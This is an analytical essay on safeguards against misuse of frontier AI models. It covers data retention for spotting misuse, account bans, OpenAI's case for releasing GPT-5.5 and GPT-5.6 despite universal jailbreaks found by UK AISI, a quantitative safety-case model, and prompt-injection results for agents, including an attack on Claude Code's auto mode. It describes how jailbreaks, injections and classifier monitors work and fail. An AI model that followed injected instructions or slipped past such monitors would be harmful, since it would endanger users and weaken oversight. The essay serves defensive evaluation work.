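One resulting recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request, so that attackers learn less from each failure. This conflicts with what legitimate users want. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it hid the safeguards that restricted work on frontier language models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. A reasonable compromise would be to tell users when a less capable model has answered, without revealing which layer made the decision.

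UK AISI recommends a layered approach with no single point of failure, especially not one that attackers can optimise against directly. It also advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because it doubts that better classifiers would stop its attack if they only judged one request at a time.

### Keeping data to find patterns

A developer can't look for patterns across requests that it has deleted. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the model's outputs. In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and began keeping all prompts and outputs from those models for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data.

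Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only over many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt or runs a long campaign of espionage or extortion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

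The main drawback is reduced privacy. A bank or law firm may be unable to let another company hold its clients' information, even for a month. Anthropic tried to protect privacy by limiting who can read the data. By default, none of its staff can. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It also says it doesn't train models on this data.

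Many customers still objected. Anthropic had expected this and wrote in a risk report that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI soon announced a different approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure, or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys that only the customers hold.

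Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system the company had designed with more than 100 customers, and a public beta followed in November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can look at the conversations. The customer also pays for the storage, a cost Anthropic expects to be "immaterial".

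This greatly improves privacy, and it should work well when criminals have stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer then has a strong reason to investigate. It is weaker when the customer, or an employee who handles the alerts, is misusing the model. Anthropic would then have to decide what to do without seeing what happened. Attacks spread over several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognise if the software scans each company's data separately.

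The changeover also leaves a gap in protection. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal business applications until they move to the new system. The real-time classifiers still cover this traffic, but Anthropic had argued in September that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient". The exception is easier to defend if these customers are unlikely to misuse the models themselves, but someone else could still do so with stolen credentials.

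### Bans and fast patches

Monitoring reduces risk only if the developer acts on what it finds, often by banning the account. UK AISI ran its attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. An attacker who needs a very large number of attempts would therefore need many accounts. But distillation operations often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic.

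A wrongful ban harms a customer far more than a wrongly blocked request, so a developer needs stronger evidence before banning an account. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month would expect five flags, and a rule that banned accounts after five flags would ban many such companies. A wide safety margin makes this worse, because a flag is weaker evidence of misuse when the classifier deliberately flags a lot of ordinary programming. Developers that use wide margins should base bans on flags in the core harmful categories, or have people review an account before banning it.

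Fast patching lets a developer release sooner and fix weaknesses as they appear, but classifiers built in haste tend to be less precise. Anthropic added a classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Patching works best against a specific technique that the developer can describe and collect examples of. UK AISI's attack is harder to patch because it is a general method for generating jailbreaks, and it can produce new ones after the existing ones are blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures aimed at the method before AISI published its results.

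## Arguing for release when jailbreaks are known

In 2026, OpenAI twice released a model after government testers had found universal jailbreaks for it. Both times, OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards were good enough. A developer in that position can make about seven arguments for release, and these two cases are a good test of them because OpenAI published much of what it knew.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

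OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". UK AISI had tested the cybersecurity safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, which took expert red-teamers six hours to develop. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

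OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI had other evidence from separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. The launch configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But blocking those jailbreaks doesn't show that the system would block AISI's, or a close variation of it. Retrying a finished jailbreak takes much less time than inventing one, so a retest on a working version would probably have delayed the release very little.

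### GPT-5.6 and a jailbreak in every round

Three months later, after a limited preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes considerably more protection and testing than GPT-5.5 had. The added protections mattered because, without them, Sol resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests.

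Like GPT-5.5, the new models had a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It passes them to a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, which identifies the kind of threat an answer poses and blocks the high-risk ones. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity much as Anthropic's probe does. If they detect signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer.

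On OpenAI's test set, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline examples, so the cybersecurity miss rate of about one in five is higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. But an attacker would look for exactly such examples.

OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model makes hundreds of calls to software tools. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its abilities. With blocking on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

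Four private red-teaming organisations tested the system for more than a month. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

AISI had similar access and also knew the exact wording of the policy. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. In every round up to launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Some worked for long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed them within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public benchmarks for offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI described the fixes more cautiously than it did for the private testers, saying that as of launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI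 reported. AISI expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

The CyberGym result should therefore not carry much weight. It shows that OpenAI blocked the best attack its own search had found, while people at AISI kept finding others. GPU hours measure how much computing OpenAI used in its search, but they are a poor measure of how many kinds of attack the search covered.

### "No safeguard is perfect"

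OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks. AISI's testing strongly supports this, since it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

However, the argument applies equally well to every release. A developer whose safeguards fail in ten minutes can make it as truthfully as one whose safeguards last for months. It rules out perfection as the standard, but the developer still has to propose another standard and show that the model meets it.

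OpenAI's standard is that an attacker should need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. A few hours of work by a small expert team doesn't obviously qualify. OpenAI could reply that AISI's team had privileged information and that an outsider would have needed much longer for the same attack. That may well be true, but to support it, OpenAI would need to have equally skilled testers attack the ordinary product and compare their times with a minimum it had written down beforehand.

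### "Severe harm takes many steps"

This is OpenAI's most important argument on cybersecurity. Its threat model concentrates on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets an attack spread by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. OpenAI reasons that a model needs dozens or hundreds of turns to help meaningfully with such attacks, and that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially".

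Whether the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns and a jailbreak works 90% of the time on each turn, independently. The chance of getting through all 100 without a refusal is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a single refusal forces the attacker to start over, the effort does grow exponentially. If the attacker can reword the refused request and continue, the whole attack takes about 111 attempts (100 ÷ 0.9), and the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns. OpenAI's reasoning is therefore strongest if repeated refusals lead to a ban that makes the attacker lose their progress.

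A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty for an attacker, who can use the same method on every turn. OpenAI accepts this, and says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that unlock a single task. AISI's results are awkward for this position because AISI found universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI's threat model depends on preventing, in every round. The attacks worked on long agent tasks as well as on single questions.

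OpenAI can still reply that a jailbroken model couldn't complete the attack by itself, so the attacker would have to provide the missing skill. In its tests, Sol and Terra found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target by themselves. Irregular, a security company that tested Sol, also found that it was still weak against such targets, and reported that it solved 19 of 197 challenges in the company's hardest test. GPT-5.5 had similar limits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had then completed. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning in *GPT-5.6*, and argues that preventing an attacker from joining the steps together removes most of the danger, even if the model helps with some of them.

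This reply depends more on the model's limits than on its safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a safety case based on "inability", meaning that the model can't do the harm, from one based on measures to prevent misuse. An inability case stops being valid as models become more capable.

The argument is also weaker for easier targets. Breaking into a small clinic that runs outdated software takes fewer steps than breaking into a bank. OpenAI says that its recent models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in systems without strong protection, possibly on a large scale. It wants to stop moderately skilled groups from attacking many such systems at once.

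A developer could test the argument fairly directly by giving red-teamers a working universal jailbreak and having them attack a simulated company network with account bans in force. It would then compare how much of the attack they completed with how much a team without a jailbreak completed.

### "Safeguards make attacks expensive"

A safeguard that fails can still be useful if most attackers give up first. There is some evidence of this for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques on it and found no universal jailbreaks, so an attacker who only knew published techniques would probably have struggled. AISI's experts usually needed a few hours to jailbreak it.

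How much the work of finding a jailbreak deters attackers therefore depends a great deal on who they are. OpenAI's threat model includes mid-tier nation states, cyber terrorist groups and cybercrime operations. Some of these could hire people as capable as AISI's, and could easily afford a day of an expert's work. Finding a jailbreak could be a real obstacle for a lone amateur, but only until somebody publishes or sells one that works.

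AISI's testers can read the monitor's reasoning and learn why an attempt failed, while an ordinary user has to guess. Hours of work with that access could correspond to days or weeks without it. Testing this way is sensible because it finds more weaknesses for the same money, but it doesn't give the developer a direct estimate of how much work an attack would take an outsider.

To support the argument, a developer needs to measure how long testers at several skill levels take to find a jailbreak through the normal product, and to estimate separately how much bans slow them down. The price of a working jailbreak on criminal markets would be even better evidence, since it reflects what attackers pay. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on these markets whenever the price falls to what an amateur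 might afford.

### "Other tools give the same help"

If an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, a jailbreak on the new model adds little. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, provides some support. He cites AISI's finding that GPT-5.5, which was generally available, is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding security flaws, and an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding from the user.

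An expert who can build the scaffolding may get equal results from the cheaper model, while an amateur may get nothing useful from it. Two models can therefore score the same when experts use them but differ greatly in how much they help amateurs, the people a safeguard is most likely to stop. A model that is good at finding flaws may also be poor at exploiting them.

A more general problem with this argument is that developers can reuse it for every release. By July, GPT-5.5 was one of the "other tools" to which OpenAI could compare GPT-5.6. If every company cites the last release as proof that its own adds little, the help available to attackers keeps growing, though no single release seems responsible. A developer can answer that this is a problem for governments or the whole industry, and that holding back one model wouldn't take GPT-5.5 away from anyone. I think that answer is correct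 but incomplete.

 It does mean that the developer has to compare the new model, jailbroken, with what attackers can already use.

OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that a jailbroken GPT-5.6 helps criminals no more than existing tools do, because it advertised Sol to customers as "a step function better than GPT-5.5", as Mowshowitz quotes. The right evidence would be a trial in which people of similar skill attempt the same harmful task in a safe environment, some with the jailbroken model and others with the best existing tools.

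### "Defenders gain more than attackers"

OpenAI considers broad access to dual-use cybersecurity abilities "currently a net positive". Its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders have a chance to repair their systems first. OpenAI says this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

Broad access could be good overall without making the jailbreaks acceptable. Defenders get most of the benefit of access from requests that OpenAI allows, and those who need more can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A jailbreak mainly unlocks the requests that OpenAI blocks because it thinks they are too dangerous.

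Those who favor release reply that a developer usually can't close the gaps without also hurting defenders. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can get in the way of legitimate users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Waiting for better safeguards also leaves defenders without the model in the meantime. Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI's classifiers can tell defensive work from offensive work, releasing Sol quickly would make the world safer from cyberattacks.

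Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainers have written a patch and users have installed it, and attackers can exploit unpatched machines in the meantime. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders can use a new ability before criminals can get it cheaply. The buffer lasts only while jailbreaks remain hard to find. The benefit to defenders therefore can't replace a strong safeguard, because their head start partly depends on having one.

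A developer could support its claim by counting the serious flaws that defenders fixed with the model's help, measuring how long users took to install the patches, and comparing these results with known misuse. It would have to release the model to a limited group first, since nobody can collect such data before any release.

### "We can patch what people find"

OpenAI promises to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people report them, and to run automated red teaming continuously after launch. Patching known jailbreaks is better than leaving them open, and it is much easier on a hosted model than on one that users have downloaded.

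But the rounds with AISI also tested patching. Each time OpenAI improved the system, AISI found another universal jailbreak, and AISI expected this to continue. This suggests that the fixes stopped particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

AISI found a jailbreak in every round, but patching could still have helped if each one took longer to find than the last. An increase from three hours to three days, for example, would be a good sign. OpenAI reports only that AISI "often" needed hours and gives no times for individual rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether the system was getting harder to break.

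Clymer and colleagues propose a way to test the patching process. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it to make several variations and gives each to a different red-teamer, who tries to get as much harmful help as possible before the developer patches it. If the developer can stop the original but not the variations, its patches are too narrow. A retest by the people who found the jailbreak is a simpler check, but the configuration problem prevented even that for GPT-5.5.

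### "The new safeguards are better than the old ones"

OpenAI describes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as its most robust yet. It added more of them, but it is less clear whether they are harder to beat, because the published results conflict.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance to jailbreaks, without other safeguards | Baseline | Similar |
| Safe answers to severe biology requests, model only | 95.8% | 94.3% |
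| Harmless biology requests answered | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks found by AISI before launch | One, in six hours | Some in every round, often within hours |

The model itself had become slightly worse at refusing dangerous biology requests and much better at answering harmless ones. That may be a reasonable trade-off if the monitor catches the additional dangerous requests that the model no longer refuses. In cybersecurity, the main sign of progress is that the safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity. A developer can achieve that just by making the blocking threshold stricter.

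The times AISI took to break the two systems don't show a clear improvement, but they don't rule one out. OpenAI describes the special access AISI had to GPT-5.6 but doesn't say what access it had to GPT-5.5. If the testers had less information about GPT-5.5, equal times would mean that GPT-5.6 was harder to break.

Risk can also rise even when safeguards improve. If a new system lets through half as many attacks but each successful attack does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half. A comparison with the last release is therefore a weak argument for releasing a more capable model. Companies can't count on a stronger model to be harder to attack, because past gains in safeguards came from engineering investment, as Davies explained in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). To show real improvement, a developer would have the same testers attack both systems with the same access and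 budget, then estimate the harm a successful attack on each could do.

### Putting the arguments into a safety case

Each of these arguments has a weakness that one of the others might address. For example, patching is more convincing if attacks take months, and the difficulty of jailbreaking matters more if attackers have no good alternative. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how the arguments support one another.

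Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. They wanted to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm per year. The harm could be deaths or financial damage. They assume that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the ability to cause harm.

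The calculation has three stages.

1. **Red-team effort.** Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers they have obtained after each hour of work.
2. **Attacker delay.** The developer uses these records to estimate how much longer a real attack would take because of the safeguards. It tests account bans separately, with a second red team that tries to get around identity checks, and adds the time that bans would cost.
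3. **Expected harm.** Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time and how much damage a success would do.

Written out, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time different attackers put in, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who puts in time *t* succeeds. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers.

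Safeguards affect the calculation through *p*. If an attacker with an unguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer then counts how many attackers would still be trying by then.

#### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Twenty people a year attempt an attack that needs 60 answers from the model, and each can use two a day. One in ten of those who get all 60 succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage. Without a model, the same work takes 200 days. The developer will accept up to $10 million of added harm a year.

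| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 2% | 0.04 | $2 million |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1 | $50 million |
| Safeguards that cost two days per answer | 150 | 5% | 0.1 | $5 million |
| Universal jailbreak found in one day, never patched | 31 | About 50% | About 1 | About $50 million |
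| As above, but every jailbreak stops working after a day | 60 | 25% | 0.5 | $25 million |

The model's contribution is the difference from the first row. Working safeguards reduce that contribution from $48 million to $3 million, so the developer can release the model. A jailbreak found in a day brings it back to about $48 million.

The jailbreak invalidates the second stage, attacker delay. The harmful requests are still representative and the damage estimate hasn't changed, but *E*(*r*) no longer grows with the number of requests. The attacker spends one day searching and then gets the other answers with almost no extra effort.

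The last row shows the effect of fast patching. If each jailbreak works for one day, the attacker gets two answers from it and needs 30 jailbreaks to get all 60. Patching halves the damage because the attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks. The added harm is still $23 million, more than twice the limit, because this attacker can find a new one every day. Patching would be enough only if new jailbreaks took considerably longer to find.

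#### What the two releases would have had to show

Clymer and colleagues designed their case around novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They use more skilled red-teamers and pay them well for breaking the safeguards, so that the estimated delay errs on the short side. On this approach, if someone finds a jailbreak in six hours, the developer should assume the safeguards cause almost no delay, unless it has good evidence that novices would need much longer and couldn't get the jailbreak from someone else. The developer can't assume a longer delay with much confidence for the state-backed groups and criminal organisations in OpenAI's threat model.

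The safety case also requires the deployed safeguards to be at least as strong as the tested ones. AISI successfully attacked a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI then changed, and the configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the replacement. OpenAI's other red-teaming campaigns partly fill this gap, but they don't show whether AISI's method still worked.

After release, the developer in the example keeps paying red-teamers to look for jailbreaks, including on social media and criminal markets, and promises to bring the risk back down within a month if it rises towards the limit. If patches don't work, it restricts access to the model. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond. The one-month deadline is arbitrary and would be too slow for the attack in the table, which takes only 31 days with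 a jailbreak. Some cyberattacks could be faster still. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to justify when a few requests can do great harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

OpenAI published no estimate of this kind for either model. Its system card for GPT-5.6 summarises a longer internal report, so the company may have done more of this work than it published. Judging by the public evidence, its best argument for release was that even a jailbroken GPT-5.6 would struggle to complete a severe attack on a well-protected target. The argument that attackers would find the safeguards hard to get past was its weakest, because AISI's experts repeatedly got past them.

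Clymer and colleagues call their quantitative version of the argument a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that a developer who chooses the most cautious value every time may end up "crying wolf". Some comparisons in the model are more reliable than its totals. In the worked example, unguarded use does ten times as much damage as use with working safeguards, whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000, and whether a successful one does $50 million in damage or $5 billion. That ratio depends on how long the safeguards delay an attacker and how many attackers persist that long, so the time red-teamers take to get past the safeguards is one of the most valuable measurements a developer can collect before release.

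## Shipping agents that remain open to prompt injection

With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned mainly for attacks by its own users, who need an account and can lose it. Someone attempting a prompt injection doesn't need an account, and every agent that reads the planted text gives them another attempt without further effort.

How much harm an agent's user suffers depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a filter misses 1% of hostile pages, and three products each open 1,000 such pages a month (these numbers are invented). Ten injections get past the filter in each product, but the amount of harm they do differs greatly between products.

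| Product | What it can do | What ten successful injections could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that summarises pages | Write text for the user to read | Ten misleading summaries |
| Browser agent with access to the user's accounts | Send messages, fill in forms, buy things | Ten emails or payments in users' names |
| Coding agent on a programmer's computer | Run programs, read files and stored passwords | Ten computers running an attacker's code |

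A 1% miss rate might be tolerable in a summariser but is far too high for a coding agent. Browser agents are also hard to protect because they read so much. Anthropic notes that any web page, embedded document or advertisement can carry hostile instructions.

### Injection results for current models

Models have become much harder to hijack since 2025. That year, strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time, within ten attempts 33.6%, and within 100 attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as still a meaningful risk.

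Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes newer Gray Swan results for several companies' models. Most of the figures below come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the card. The Opus 4.8 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
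|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would have been about 38%, nearly twice the measured figure. Gray Swan's own tracker lists 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is close to Opus 5's figure, but the two may come from different sets of attacks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, though Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

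OpenAI says that, averaged over single queries, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that place hostile instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%. The share that succeeded therefore fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models against injection, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

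OpenAI has dropped an older test that used known attacks on connectors (links to services such as email) because recent models nearly always passed it. OpenAI's August system card for GPT-5.6 lists a perfect score of 1.000 on those attacks for the August version of Sol. Gray Swan's attacks had beaten the July version 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

Some tests compare agents with and without the safeguards around the model. In the table below, the Opus 4.6 figures come from a VentureBeat report and the Opus 4.8 figures from a later one. The other two rows come from a test Anthropic commissioned of its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

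| Agent | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, in a browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 1 | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models, in Claude Code | 1 | 0.09% | 0% |

Safeguards made Opus 4.8 about 60 times harder to hijack in a browser. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. But an attacker who had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 with safeguards on still succeeded more than half the time.

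The same model can also perform very differently in different products. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts without any safeguards. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) argues that only the available actions had changed. That is probably an overstatement, because an agent that reads a screen also takes in different material from one that reads code, which changes where an attacker can hide text. Still, a developer can't assume that a good result in one product will hold in another.

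### The 0% result for Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action. Users could avoid these requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, or by switching off permission checks. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions. Simon Willison explains in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier reviews the conversation before an action runs and checks whether the action matches what the user asked for. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, skip the classifier.

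Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Anthropic mainly argued that people are poor at reviewing permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

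The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because they had nothing of their own at risk. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the general finding is plausible. The 89% figure is weaker evidence of how auto mode would perform against an attacker, who would try to make a dangerous command look ordinary.

Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

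#### Why 720 runs are not 720 scenarios

Running one scenario ten times largely repeats the same test. Suppose 2% of all possible scenarios succeed against the agent every time and the rest never do. A tester who draws 72 scenarios at random has a 23% chance of missing all the ones that succeed (0.98^72), and running each scenario ten times doesn't change that. With 720 different scenarios, the chance would be about one in two million.

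Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how strongly results from the same scenario agree. *ρ* is 0 if they agree no more than results from different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. The last column applies the rule of three to a result of no successes.

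| *ρ* | Effective sample size | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

Repeated runs still help catch attacks that work only occasionally. An attack with a 20% chance of success would fail a single run 80% of the time, but would fail all ten only 11% of the time. However, repeated runs can't test kinds of attack that are missing from the 72 scenarios.

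Those scenarios were also not adaptive tests of the models in the results, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. This made the comparison fairer, since no tested model faced an attack built specifically for it, but a real attacker would develop an attack on the current product.

The zero is even weaker evidence for auto mode itself. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, the latest Claude models still let through only 0.09% of attacks on average. If that average covers three models with 720 runs each, that is about two successes, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. In a more informative test from the same announcement, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic rightly cautions that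 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, most of which doesn't come from people trying to defeat the classifier.

#### Rehberger's attack

Twelve days after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he had got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code during a routine task. He ran three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four successes.

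With three successes in only five runs, the true success rate for that version could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would be alarming for an agent that can run programs on a user's computer. Rehberger doesn't present his figures as a general success rate, but they still show that auto mode can fail badly.

Rehberger's result and Anthropic's can both be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over varied attacks and Rehberger tested a single attack designed for this product.

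There is also some dispute about whether this was prompt injection. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's objection that the model never followed hostile instructions from the website. Instead, the attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that its own choices led to the harm. On a narrow definition, Anthropic's 0% for prompt injection still stands. The distinction doesn't help the user, whose computer runs the attacker's code either way, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions may find none in this kind of attack.

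In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier that blocks commands that seem destructive can therefore interfere with a clean-up.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier", not a security guarantee. Anthropic likewise warned in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. But the announcement also featured the 0% result prominently, and many users would reasonably have concluded from that that they could stop worrying about injection.

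### Why developers release agents anyway

Few people expect a complete solution to prompt injection. In December 2025, two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist, Fortune (2025) reported. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved at the model level. SuperAlign explains that this is because current models can't reliably separate instructions from the data they are only meant to read. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

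As with jailbreaks, this doesn't show that any particular agent is safe enough, and developers rely on several other measures to make that case.

#### Confirmations

A user who has to approve a payment can stop it even if the agent has been hijacked, but this works only if the agent asks rarely enough that the user considers each request. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are disagreements about the work, but people evidently read plans more carefully than routine prompts.

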